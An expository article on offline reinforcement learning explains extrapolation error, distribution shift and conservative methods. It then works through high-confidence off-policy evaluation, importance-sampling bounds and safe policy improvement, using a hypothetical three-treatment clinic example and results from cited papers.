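# Offline Reinforcement Learning, Safe Policy Improvement and Conservatism

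## Learning from logged decisions without trying new ones

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions. The program observes a situation, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its later choices to increase its total reward. It usually learns by trial and error, so it makes poor choices at first. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, the program must learn a better decision rule using only a fixed record of decisions that people or other programs have already made and what happened afterwards. No one uses the new rule until training has ended.

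Learning from logged decisions is attractive wherever trial and error does harm. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained program treat patients, and would not accept a half-trained one. Hospitals do, however, hold treatment histories in which each physician's choice can serve as a logged action. A sales chatbot raises a milder version of the problem, because every trial involves a real customer. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) note in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that software running on many separate devices is hard to patch quickly, and that the outcome of a crop treatment or clinical test may take years to appear, so a bad update can stay in use for a long time. Practicing in a simulator avoids the harm, but Blondé, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet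 (2021) observe in *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that faithful simulators take great effort to build and that a policy that does well in one may still fail outside it.

### States, actions and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in a *state* s (for a patient, the current measurements) and takes an *action* a (a drug, a dose). The environment then returns a *reward* r and moves to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. One run from start to finish is an episode. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, with each later reward shrunk by a *discount* factor γ between 0 and 1:

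$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

A *policy* π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Two functions measure how good it is. The state value V is the expected return from a state when the policy makes every choice, and the action value Q is the expected return from taking a particular action first and following the policy afterwards:

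$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G \mid s_0 = s\,], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\,]$$

Q is the more useful of the two for learning, because anyone who knows it can improve the policy by taking the action with the highest Q in each state. It also satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, by which the value of an action now equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

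$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^\pi(s',a')\Big]$$

Most learning algorithms start from a guess at Q and adjust it until the two sides roughly agree.

The *behavior policy* is whatever made the logged decisions, such as a hospital's physicians or last year's software. The *baseline policy* is the one that the new policy must perform at least as well as. Usually they are the same. They differ when, for example, a hospital wants to improve on its written guideline but its records come from doctors who often departed from it.

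### The guarantee

Laroche and colleagues begin from a condition that they take from Delage and Mannor, who called it the percentile criterion. Write ρ(π) for the expected return of a policy π from the start of an episode, and π_b for the baseline. Then π is a safe policy improvement if

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi) \ge \rho(\pi_b) - \zeta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here the tolerance ζ (zeta) is the most that the new policy's expected return may fall below the baseline's, and δ (delta) is the maximum allowed probability that it falls further. With ζ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the new policy's expected return must be no more than 0.01 below the baseline's with at least 95% probability.

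The meaning of the probability depends on the method. Laroche and colleagues' version takes the data as given and the environment as uncertain, so the statement holds for environments that together account for 95% of the probability assigned after seeing the data. Methods based on importance weights treat the environment as fixed and the log as a random sample, so if the hospital could collect its records afresh many times and train on each set, at most 5% of the runs would produce a policy below the threshold. Laroche and colleagues call the first kind of bound Bayesian and the second frequentist.

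A learner that outputs the baseline unchanged satisfies the inequality with ζ and δ both at zero. The criterion is therefore paired with an objective, which is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy it. "Safe" here refers only to the risk of being wrong about the environment because the data are limited. Laroche and colleagues set aside other safety concerns in reinforcement learning, such as whether people can interrupt the system.

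### Three treatments

A learner can easily break this condition. In a hypothetical example, a clinic has records of 1,000 patients with the same complaint. Each received one treatment, which the old policy chose at random: A with probability 90%, B with 9%, and C with 1%. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the episode then ends, so a treatment's Q-value is its success rate.

| Treatment | Patients | Successes | Observed rate |
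|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 540 | 0.60 |
| B | 90 | 63 | 0.70 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| All (the baseline) | 1,000 | 612 | 0.612 |

The naive learner treats the observed averages as the true values and finds the best policy under them. Laroche and colleagues call this Basic RL and use it for comparison. Based on ten patients, it gives everyone C, with a forecast success rate of 0.9 compared with the baseline's 0.612.

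C may really be that good. But if its true success rate were 0.6, the same as A's, ten patients would still produce nine or more successes about 4.6% of the time. That risk is modest for one rare treatment. With twenty rare treatments, each given to ten patients and each with a true rate of 0.6, the chance that at least one shows nine or more successes is about 61%, and the naive learner will pick that one. Estimates that are too low can make the clinic miss an improvement, but because the learner picks the treatment with the highest estimate, it tends to adopt one whose estimate is too high.

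In ordinary reinforcement learning, overestimating an action leads the learner to try it, and the results bring the estimate down. Suppose C's true rate is 0.6 and the clinic starts giving it to new patients. If twelve of the next twenty recover, C's record becomes 21 out of 30, level with B's 0.70, and a few more failures would push it below. Offline, no new patients receive C, so its estimate stays at 0.9 however long training runs.

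### Many decisions in a row

The learner can overestimate the value of treatment C. In a problem with many steps, that error also spreads to its value estimates for other choices, including ones with ample data.

The usual algorithm for learning Q from logs of other policies' behavior is Q-learning. For each logged step from s to s′ it moves the estimate toward a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

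The reward r comes from the log. The second term is the learner's own estimate for the next state, and the maximum runs over all actions available there, including those that rarely appear in the log. Suppose the three-treatment decision follows an earlier visit, where the clinic either treats the patient immediately, which succeeds 80% of the time over thousands of records, or refers the patient to the choice among A, B and C. Ignoring the discount, the target for "refer" is the largest of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, so the learner values a referral at 0.9, refers every patient, and gives them all C. If C's true rate is 0.6, the learner has replaced an 80% treatment with a 60% one. The error in the estimate for C, which was seen ten times, has spread to the estimate for referral, which has 1,000 records, and more records of referrals would not correct it.

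In real problems, states rarely repeat exactly, which adds another source of error. The log may not contain a patient's exact combination of blood pressure and heart rate, so the learner fits a neural network that maps any state and action to a value. For actions without nearby data, the network's output is an extrapolation. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the resulting mistakes *extrapolation error* and traced them to three related causes. First, the log may lack the action altogether, and the estimate can then be arbitrarily bad. Second, it may contain the action too few times to estimate how often each outcome follows, as with C. Third, even with enough records, training weights each one equally, so the network mostly fits what the behavior policy did often. In the clinic's log, C accounts for 1% of the training examples,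 so even a large error on C adds little to the average error.

Extrapolation and copying can together amplify an error. Suppose every reward in a task is zero, so every true value is zero, and the network's estimate for some untested action is always 5% above its estimate for the logged one. If each round of updates copies the untested action's value with γ = 0.99, the logged action's estimate is multiplied by 0.99 × 1.05 = 1.0395 each time, and an initial error of 1 grows to about 48 after a hundred rounds. If the learner copied the logged action's value instead, the error would shrink to 0.37.

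A policy learned from a log can fail even when every logged action is optimal. Fujimoto and colleagues give a two-state example in which the only way to earn a reward is to take action a₁ in state s₀. The best policy then takes a₀ in s₁ to return to s₀. The log contains one example of each of these two steps. They apply kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older method that estimates an action's value in one state by averaging over states where the log contains that action. The method estimates both logged values correctly. But the log contains a₁ only in s₀, where it earns a reward, so the method assigns the same high value to a₁ in s₁. The resulting policy chooses a₁ in both states, even though it earns nothing in s₁.

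These are all examples of *distribution shift*, the mismatch between the states and actions in the data and those that the new policy would produce. Levine and colleagues distinguish its effects during training from those once the policy is in use. During training, only the actions shift, because the algorithm evaluates the actions it prefers in states taken from the log. Once the policy is in use, the states shift too, because a slightly different action leads to a slightly different state, where the policy has less data to rely on and makes more mistakes.

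They illustrate the second effect with a result by Ross and colleagues about plain imitation. Suppose a learner is given the correct action for every logged state and errs with probability ε on states like those. Over an episode of H steps, the best general bound on its expected mistakes grows as H²ε, because one early mistake can take it into unfamiliar states for the rest of the episode. If the learner can instead collect correct actions for the states it reaches itself, the bound grows as Hε. For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, those terms are 10 mistakes and 0.1. Offline reinforcement learning is harder than this because nobody supplies the correct actions and the learner has to depart from the logged behavior to improve on it.

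Q-learning and related methods are "off-policy", meaning that they can learn from actions that a different policy chose, so in principle one could run them offline just by switching off data collection. But they normally learn from a replay buffer, a store of the learner's own recent experience. Blondé and colleagues explain that this buffer holds data from a mixture of past versions of the current policy, so its contents change as the policy does, which limits the mismatch between them. A fixed log doesn't change with the policy, so the mismatch can grow without bound.

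### The diagnostic experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this directly. They used DDPG, a standard off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, which trains one network to estimate Q and a second to output the action with the highest estimate. Their main task was Hopper-v1, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. In each experiment one DDPG agent gathered data in the simulator, and a second agent learned from those data without acting in the simulator itself, except for periodic tests of its performance. They varied the data in three ways:

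- **Final buffer.** The first agent trained for a million steps with heavy random noise on its actions, so that the log would cover many states and actions. The second agent then trained on the complete log.
- **Concurrent.** Both agents trained side by side for a million steps on the same growing store of data, which the first agent collected with lighter noise.
- **Imitation.** A fully trained agent acted as an expert and recorded a million steps for the second agent to learn from.

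They ran each experiment with five random seeds and tested the agents every 5,000 steps over ten noise-free episodes. They also checked the value estimates by running the second agent's policy from 100 sampled state-action pairs and adding up the discounted rewards it earned.

The second agent did much worse than the first in all three settings. The concurrent result is the most informative because the two agents shared an algorithm and a dataset, and differed in their starting networks and in which one chose the actions. A large gap still appeared in every trial. The second agent's value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. In the final-buffer setting, the second agent's estimates were unstable and it performed poorly despite the data's broad coverage. With expert data, it soon abandoned the expert's actions for others that it wrongly valued more highly, and it failed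 to learn the task.

These results come from small simulated tasks with one algorithm, and the failure did not occur in every task the paper tested. On two toy problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, DDPG learned successfully from just 5,000 steps of purely random behavior. The paper attributes this to the small space, which random actions are enough to cover. Levine and colleagues cite a larger exception, a robot-grasping system called QT-Opt, which learned an effective policy by Q-learning from about 500,000 logged grasps, although further practice on the robot still improved it considerably. The naive approach can therefore work when the log is rich enough for the task, but its value estimates are not a reliable way to detect an inadequate log.

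Fujimoto returned to the question with other co-authors in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), this time on several Atari games with data from a single behavior policy. The existing algorithms again did worse than the policy that produced the data, and those that performed best also had the steadiest value estimates.

A later study of why this gap arises corrects part of the account above. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games with a version of deep Q-learning. The passive agent again generally failed where its active counterpart succeeded. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, on average, even though they had trained on the same batches in the same order.

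They then ruled out the Bellman update as the cause of the passive network's failure in steps, mostly using four representative games. When they trained the passive network on the same targets as the active network, it no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. In a harsher test, they froze a trained agent and continued training an exact copy of it on data that the original generated. The copy started at near-optimal play, but its performance soon collapsed. The same happened when they replaced Q-learning with plain regression on the frozen policy's returns, where the training targets use neither a maximum nor an estimate of the next state's value.

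Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the root cause of the failure is a network that extrapolates badly to actions the data barely cover, and that copying values forward only amplifies it. When the active agent took more random actions, which put more alternatives into the data, the passive agent's relative performance improved substantially. Extra randomness in the game itself, which adds no new actions to the log, made no real difference. Further training on the same data made performance worse. The gap between the two agents shrank substantially when 10 to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and vanished when half of it did.

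This fits the three-treatment example, where the naive learner goes wrong even though there is no later state to copy from. A poor estimate for a rare action, combined with a rule that picks the action with the highest estimate, is enough to cause the error. Long sequences of decisions make the damage larger and harder to trace.

### Test the policy, restrict it, or lower the estimates

One approach is to train the new policy as usual and test it before deployment. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the policy's expected return from the old log, typically with importance weights, which count a logged decision more heavily the more likely the new policy is to make it. The policy is deployed only if a statistical lower bound on its expected return exceeds the baseline's return. If only ten patients in the log received C, a policy of giving everyone C would have to pass this test on data from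 those ten.

Some methods build caution into training by restricting the policy. Laroche and colleagues' safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) keeps the baseline's probability for any action that appears too rarely in the log. If ten patients count as too few, C stays at 1% and the learner can redistribute only the other 99%. BCQ, which Fujimoto and colleagues propose for continuous actions, chooses among actions that resemble the logged ones.

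Lowering the value estimates leaves every action open but makes the poorly documented ones look worse. In this approach, called *pessimism*, the learner chooses using estimates that are reduced more where the data are thin, so C's 0.9 would lose far more than A's 0.6. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) does something similar in a neural network by lowering the values of actions that the log does not support.

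The approaches overlap in practice, and no single method suits every log. Blondé and colleagues reimplemented the leading offline methods and ran them on data ranging from random play to expert demonstrations. No method beat the others at both ends of that range.

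## Proving from old data that a new policy is good enough

Suppose the clinic in the three-treatment example considers giving every patient B. B succeeded for 63 of 90 patients, a rate of 0.70, compared with 0.612 for the baseline policy. Before switching, the clinic wants to be 95% sure that "always B" does at least as well as the baseline, and its only evidence is the 1,000 old records. *High-confidence off-policy evaluation* uses such records to compute a lower bound on the new policy's expected return that is correct with probability at least 1−δ.

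### Reweighting the old records

Importance sampling weights each logged episode by how much likelier it is under the new policy than under the behavior policy. Call the record of one episode a trajectory τ, and write β for the behavior policy. The probability of a trajectory under a policy π is

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where d gives the probabilities of the first state, P those of each next state, and H is the number of steps. Dividing p_π by p_β cancels d and P, because the environment is the same under both policies. What remains is the importance weight:

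$$w(\tau) = \frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\beta(\tau)} = \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The estimate of ρ(π) is the average of w(τ)R(τ) over the logged trajectories, where R(τ) is the return rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It doesn't require a model of how patients respond to treatment, but it does require the behavior policy's probabilities. Software can record these probabilities as it makes decisions, but an analyst has to estimate them when physicians made the decisions.

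The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated logs:

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[\,w(\tau)R(\tau)\,] = \sum_\tau p_\beta(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\beta(\tau)}\,R(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\,R(\tau) = \rho(\pi)$$

The sum covers only trajectories that the behavior policy can produce. If the new policy sometimes takes an action that the behavior policy never takes, the terms for those trajectories are missing, which in effect values everything after that action at zero. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows that the estimate is then too low on average, because the missing terms cannot be negative. A lower bound built on the estimate therefore remains valid.

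For "always B", each patient who received B has a weight of 1/0.09 = 11.1, and every other patient has a weight of 0. The estimate is 63 × 11.1 / 1,000 = 0.70, the same as the observed success rate. But each recovery on B counts as 11.1 recoveries, so a few more or fewer would change the estimate a lot.

### Two lower bounds

Hoeffding's inequality turns an average into a bound using only the range of the values. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the weighted returns, X̄ their average and b the largest value that any of them could take. With probability at least 1−δ,

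$$\rho(\pi) \ge \bar X - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For the clinic, b = 11.1, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. The subtracted term is 0.43, which leaves a lower bound of 0.27.

This bound is loose because it allows for the worst spread that the range permits, and 937 of the 1,000 weighted returns are zero. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give a bound that uses the sample variance V instead:

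$$\rho(\pi) \ge \bar X - \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7\,b\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

The proof combines an older inequality, which uses the unknown true variance, with a bound on how far the sample variance can fall below it. Either bound could fail, so each is allotted half the total failure probability, which is why δ becomes δ/2 inside the logarithm. The term containing the range b shrinks as 1/n, while Hoeffding's shrinks only as 1/√n.

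The sample variance for "always B" is about 7.3. The two subtracted terms are 0.23 and 0.10, so the lower bound rises to 0.37. That is still far below 0.612, so the clinic cannot certify the switch. If the proportions in the log stayed the same, the empirical Bernstein bound would exceed 0.612 at about 9,000 records, and Hoeffding's at about 24,000. Both figures assume the baseline's value is known, although the clinic has only estimated it from the same patients.

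For "always C", the naive learner's choice, each weight is 100 and the empirical Bernstein lower bound on the success rate is −0.77. Success rates cannot be negative, so this method gives no usable guarantee from the ten patients.

Much of the gap between 0.70 and 0.37 comes from the method rather than from having too few patients. A statistician could use only the 90 patients who received B and treat their outcomes as coin tosses. The exact 95% lower bound for 63 successes in 90 is about 0.61, just short of the baseline. Importance sampling is less precise because it counts each patient who received something else as a zero, which adds variance. But simple counting works only when there are few possible situations and actions, while importance sampling also covers long episodes in which no two patients follow the same path.

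### Capping the largest values

In longer episodes, the largest possible weighted return can be enormous even if nothing close to it ever occurs. Thomas and colleagues show this with a simplified version of mountain car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. They drew 100,000 episodes of at most 20 steps from a mediocre behavior policy. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible value was over a billion. A ratio of only about 2.9 at each step, multiplied over 20 steps, produces a value that large.

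Their remedy is to replace each weighted return X with Y = min(X, c) for some cap c. Lowering values can only lower their average, so any lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on the mean of X. The range is now c instead of b:

$$\rho(\pi) \ge \bar Y - \sqrt{\frac{2V_Y\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7\,c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

Setting the cap too low discards real value, while setting it too high brings back the penalty for range. The guarantee also requires choosing the cap, c, without looking at the data used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues choose it using a twentieth of the trajectories and compute the bound on the rest. On the mountain-car data, the best cap was around 100.

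They compared the capped bound with three existing bounds. One of these, Anderson's bound, uses the whole sorted sample and depends on the largest value observed rather than the largest possible value. It requires all the data to come from a single behavior policy, whereas the capped bound can combine logs from several.

| Method | 95% lower bound, mountain car |
|---|---|
| Capped returns | 0.154 |
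| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

Capping doesn't help in the clinic example. All the nonzero weighted returns there equal 11.1, so a cap below 11.1 shrinks the estimate and its uncertainty in the same proportion. Capping helps when a few rare values are much larger than the rest.

A second experiment used a simulator of online advertising that Adobe had fitted to real traffic from a large company's website. At each of 20 steps, a policy used 31 features of the visitor to choose between two classes of advertisement, and earned a reward of 1 for each click. The existing policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the proposed one 0.086, a gain of about 12%. The capped bound reached 0.077 with 2 million trajectories from the existing policy, just enough to certify an improvement, and 0.0803 with 5 million. Hoeffding's bound never rose above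 −22, even with 20 million trajectories.

The method was practical for a site with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, which can collect 2 million trajectories in weeks or less, but few hospitals have that many comparable patients. Even with 2 million trajectories, the method certified a gain of only 0.0005 clicks, about a twentieth of the true gain. The researchers remark that such a small guaranteed improvement might not justify the cost of switching.

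### Why weights grow with the length of the episode

The importance weight is a product with one factor per decision. If the clinic's patients returned for a second visit and the old policy again chose at random, a patient who received B both times would have a weight of 11.1 × 11.1 = 123. About 8 of 1,000 patients would receive B both times. With three visits, the weight would be 1,372, and the expected number of patients who received B every time would be below one.

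A policy that differs only slightly from the old one has the same problem, but it grows more slowly with the number of steps. Suppose the old policy tosses a fair coin between two actions at every step, and the new one takes the first action 60% of the time. The ratio at each step is 1.2 or 0.8, and its average square is (1.44 + 0.64)/2 = 1.04. Over H independent steps, the average squared weight is 1.04^H, which is 2.2 for 20 steps, 51 for 100 and about 2,600 for 200. When returns vary little between episodes, the number of trajectories needed for a given precision grows roughly in proportion to this average. If the new policy always takes the first action, the base is 2 instead of 1.04, and the average squared weight reaches about a million after only 20 steps.

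So the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, at a rate that depends on how much the new policy differs from the old. A shortage of data can also be hard to notice. In the 60% example at 200 steps, the average weight is exactly 1 in theory, but a typical trajectory has a weight of about 0.02. A few very rare trajectories have weights large enough to raise the average to 1, and a log of ordinary size may contain none of them. The estimate is then low but looks stable. With patient data, analysts often report an effective sample size to show how few records account for most of the total weight.

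### Getting more from each record

Some of this variance is avoidable. A treatment given on day five cannot affect what happened on day two, so weighting the reward from day two by the choice on day five adds only noise. *Per-decision* importance sampling multiplies each reward by the weight accumulated up to that step:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, w_t\, r_t, \qquad w_t = \prod_{k=0}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\beta(a_k \mid s_k)}$$

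It stays unbiased and needs no further assumptions. But when the only reward comes at the end, such as survival to discharge, it is the same as the ordinary estimator.

*Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of trajectories. This keeps every estimate within the range of the observed returns and sharply reduces the variance, but it introduces bias. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017) explain in *Bootstrapping with Models* that the bias is toward the old policy's value. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is that trajectory's return, which reflects the old policy. As data accumulate, the estimate moves toward the new policy's value, and the bias vanishes in the limit. In a small sample, however, the bias can make a harmful policy look about as good as the one in use. The estimate is also no longer an average of independent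 terms, so the Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds above do not apply to it directly.

*Doubly robust* estimators add a prediction. The analyst first fits an estimate Q̂ of the new policy's action values, then uses importance weights only to correct its errors:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \Big[\, w_{t-1}\hat V(s_t) + w_t\big(r_t - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big) \Big], \qquad w_{-1} = 1$$

Here V̂ is the average of Q̂ over the new policy's actions. If the weights are correct and Q̂ comes from separate data, the estimate is unbiased however poor Q̂ is. In a one-step problem, it is also unbiased when Q̂ is correct but the weights are wrong, which is why the method is called doubly robust. If the clinic had predicted 0.70 for B from earlier data, the corrections for the 63 successes and 27 failures would cancel, leaving the estimate at 0.70 but with about a third of the variance it had without Q̂. The empirical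 Bernstein bound would then exceed 0.612 with about 4,100 records instead of 9,000.

Thomas and Brunskill extended this estimator in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* and reported that its mean squared error was often orders of magnitude lower than that of existing methods. One version normalizes the weights, as weighted importance sampling does, and so brings back some bias. Where Q̂ is inaccurate, the corrections are large, and the product of ratios still multiplies them.

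*Marginalized* importance sampling removes the product altogether. It weights each logged step by how often the new policy would reach that state and action, relative to how often the log contains them. Write d^π(s,a) for the discounted share of steps that a policy π spends on a state-action pair, and d^D(s,a) for the pair's share of the log. For episodes without a fixed end,

$$\rho(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^D}\left[\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}\; r(s,a)\right]$$

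If earlier treatment had no effect on later visits, the ratio for "always B" would be 11.1 at each of the 20 clinic visits. Logs of 1,000 patients would contain about 1,800 uses of B, all of them informative. Ordinary importance sampling would still need a patient who received B 20 times in a row.

The saving requires the recorded state to contain everything from the past that matters. If B stops working after repeated doses and the record omits earlier doses, the method averages over patients who are not comparable. Ordinary importance sampling avoids this problem as long as both policies choose based on what the record contains. The analyst also has to fit the ratio from the log, so a confidence bound must allow for errors in the fit.

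An analyst can also bound the new policy's return using its value function, Q^π. The analyst chooses a family of candidate functions for Q^π and keeps every one that satisfies the Bellman equation on the logged data to within sampling error. The lowest value that any remaining candidate assigns to the starting states is a lower bound on the policy's return. This method avoids multiplying importance weights, but the guarantee holds only if the family contains the true Q^π, which the analyst cannot confirm from the log alone.

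### Bootstrap intervals

The bounds derived from inequalities hold for every distribution within the stated range, including very unlikely ones. A bootstrap instead assumes that the log resembles the population. It draws n trajectories from the log with replacement, computes the estimate with any of the estimators above, repeats this perhaps 2,000 times, and takes the 5th percentile of the results as the 95% lower bound.

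Hanna and colleagues point out that these intervals have strong guarantees as the data grow without limit but none for a finite sample. For example, with nine successes among the ten patients on C, a simple percentile bootstrap of the weighted estimate gives a lower bound of about 0.71, and the clinic would adopt C for everyone. An exact binomial calculation gives 0.606, just below the baseline. If all ten had recovered, the log would contain no failures to resample, so the bootstrap bound would be 1, although the exact bound is only 0.74.

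Hanna and colleagues combine the bootstrap with a model of the environment fitted to the logged steps. For each resample, they refit the model, simulate the new policy in it and record the average return. On their two test problems, this needed far less data than importance sampling, as did a bootstrap of the weighted doubly robust estimator. However, the model introduces bias because its predictions are guesses for state-action pairs missing from the log. If no model of the chosen type can match the environment, some bias remains however much data is collected. Their upper bound on this bias contains the same trajectory weight as importance sampling, so it is largest for policies that differ most from the one that produced the log.

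### Proposing a policy and then testing it

So far we have assumed that the new policy came from somewhere other than the data. If the learner must also use the data to find a policy, testing that policy on the same data is unsafe, because the search favors policies that did well in those data by chance, as the naive learner favored C.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, split the logged trajectories into two sets. They use a fifth of them to choose a single candidate policy and the rest only to test it. If the candidate's lower bound on the test data, at confidence 1 − δ, reaches the required threshold, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the old policy stays in place. Because only one candidate is tested, the probability of returning a policy below the threshold is at most δ. Testing two candidates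 on the same data could raise that probability to 2δ, and the same problem arises whenever someone chooses among many policies.

The search takes the coming test into account. For each policy it predicts, from the training data, the lower bound that the test data would give. Among the policies that it expects to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated return. If it expects none to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound. When data are scarce, it considers only mixtures of the old policy with a new one:

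$$\mu = \alpha\,\pi + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_0$$

With α = 0.5, if the old policy π₀ takes an action 40% of the time, the new policy must take it between 20% and 70% of the time. Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on part of the training data and checks on the rest, chooses α. A small α limits the possible gain but keeps the weights moderate.

In the clinic, the test set would contain 800 patients, 72 of them on B. The empirical Bernstein bound for "always B" would be 0.32, and the algorithm would return "no solution found". The clinic's current policy would fail too, because 800 patients with a 61.2% success rate give a lower bound of about 0.55. So a failed test is not evidence that the candidate is worse. A policy passes only if its estimated advantage exceeds the uncertainty in the estimate.

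Thomas and colleagues ran the test with three kinds of bound. The capped inequality keeps the guarantee exactly. The other two, a t-test and a bootstrap corrected for skewed data, rely on approximations, and Thomas and colleagues call the algorithms that use them "semi-safe". On mountain car with δ = 0.05, the capped version never changed the policy with 50 trajectories. It found improvements with 900, or with 400 when it also limited the search to mixtures. With 5,000 trajectories, all three versions reached an optimal policy.

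They also repeated the procedure, using each accepted policy to collect the next batch of data. This way, the bootstrap version found improvements from as few as 50 trajectories. No policy accepted on a small grid maze or a simulated advertising task fell below the threshold, and on mountain car the error rate stayed under 0.6% for every variant, compared with the 5% allowed. The approximations did no visible harm on these tasks, but error rates so far below the limit suggest that the test rejected policies it could have accepted. Later work on Seldonian algorithms keeps the propose-and-test design and lets users set constraints on measures other than average return.

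### Changing only the decisions that the data support

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets the learner leave some decisions to the baseline, so the data need not justify changing every decision at once. The setting is a single choice between treatment and no treatment for each patient, where patients have different characteristics. The method assumes that each option had a minimum probability κ for every kind of patient in the log, and that nothing unrecorded influenced both the choice and the outcome.

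During training, the learner can treat, not treat or abstain. If it abstains, it receives the average of the expected outcomes with and without treatment, plus a small bonus p. Abstaining therefore beats even the correct choice when the two expected outcomes differ by less than 2p. The algorithm uses half the data to find the policy with the highest estimated value and every other policy whose estimate is too close to the highest to rule out. For each of these other policies, it makes a version of the top policy that abstains wherever the two disagree. It then uses the other half of the data to choose among these versions.

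With probability at least 1−δ, the result falls short of the best policy in the class by at most a constant times

$$\frac{d\log(n/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{p\,n\,\kappa^2}$$

where d measures how varied the class of policies is. Ten times as many patients thus cut the shortfall almost tenfold. Without a bonus, the general rate is 1/√n, and ten times the data cut it only about threefold. The faster rate counts the bonus as part of the reward, however, and no patient actually receives it.

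For safe policy improvement, Sawarni and colleagues replace each abstention with the baseline's decision and test the resulting policy on held-out data. They apply the lower bound to the difference between the two policies' values. Where the new policy follows the baseline, the difference is zero and adds no noise, so the test depends on the decisions that change. The learner produces one candidate policy for each of several bonuses, tests the candidates from the smallest bonus up, and returns the first that passes. With five bonuses, each test allows a 1% chance of error instead of 5%. The bound uses a normal approximation, so the guarantee is approximate for finite samples, as it is for the semi-safe methods.

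The paper compares this method with two versions of High-Confidence Policy Improvement and with a plain learner that never abstains but faces the same kind of test. All the data were synthetic, with five patient characteristics and 200 to 5,000 records. Over more than 2,000 repetitions, the abstaining method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. The paper plots the improvement rates but does not give the percentages. With 500 records or fewer, the plain learner did better than the others. With 1,000 or more, the abstaining method improved on the baseline most often, and its accepted policies had the largest average gain.

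The comparison with the plain learner is the most informative because both methods use the same approximate test and differ mainly in whether they can abstain. One of the two older versions uses an exact bound, so it would need more data whatever policy it proposed. The advantage at 1,000 records applies to a single decision between two options. In a sequence of decisions, the weights still multiply even if the learner can abstain.

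## Keeping to the baseline where data are thin

The abstaining learner can leave some patients to the baseline, but it makes only one decision per patient. In a sequence of decisions, changing the choice in one state also changes which states come later, so a learner can't judge each change separately. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) approaches this problem with a model of the environment instead of importance weights.

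### Improving in every plausible environment

Petrik and colleagues estimate the next-state probabilities P̂ from the log and give each state-action pair an error limit e(s,a), which is larger where the data are thinner. The set Ξ (xi) contains every environment that stays within these limits:

$$\Xi = \Big\{P : \sum_{s'} \big|P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big| \le e(s,a) \ \text{ for all } s,a \Big\}$$

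The limits are set so that Ξ contains the true environment with probability at least 1−δ. A policy that does at least as well as the baseline in every environment in Ξ is therefore safe.

The usual test compares the new policy's worst return over Ξ with the baseline's best. This can reject a policy that is certain to be better. Suppose the new policy gains one more point than the baseline at a well-understood first step. Both policies then take the same action in a poorly understood state, where the result is either −10 or +10. The new policy's return is −9 or 11, and the baseline's is −10 or 10. The new policy is ahead by 1 either way, but the test compares −9 with 10 and rejects it, just as it would reject the baseline if compared with itself.

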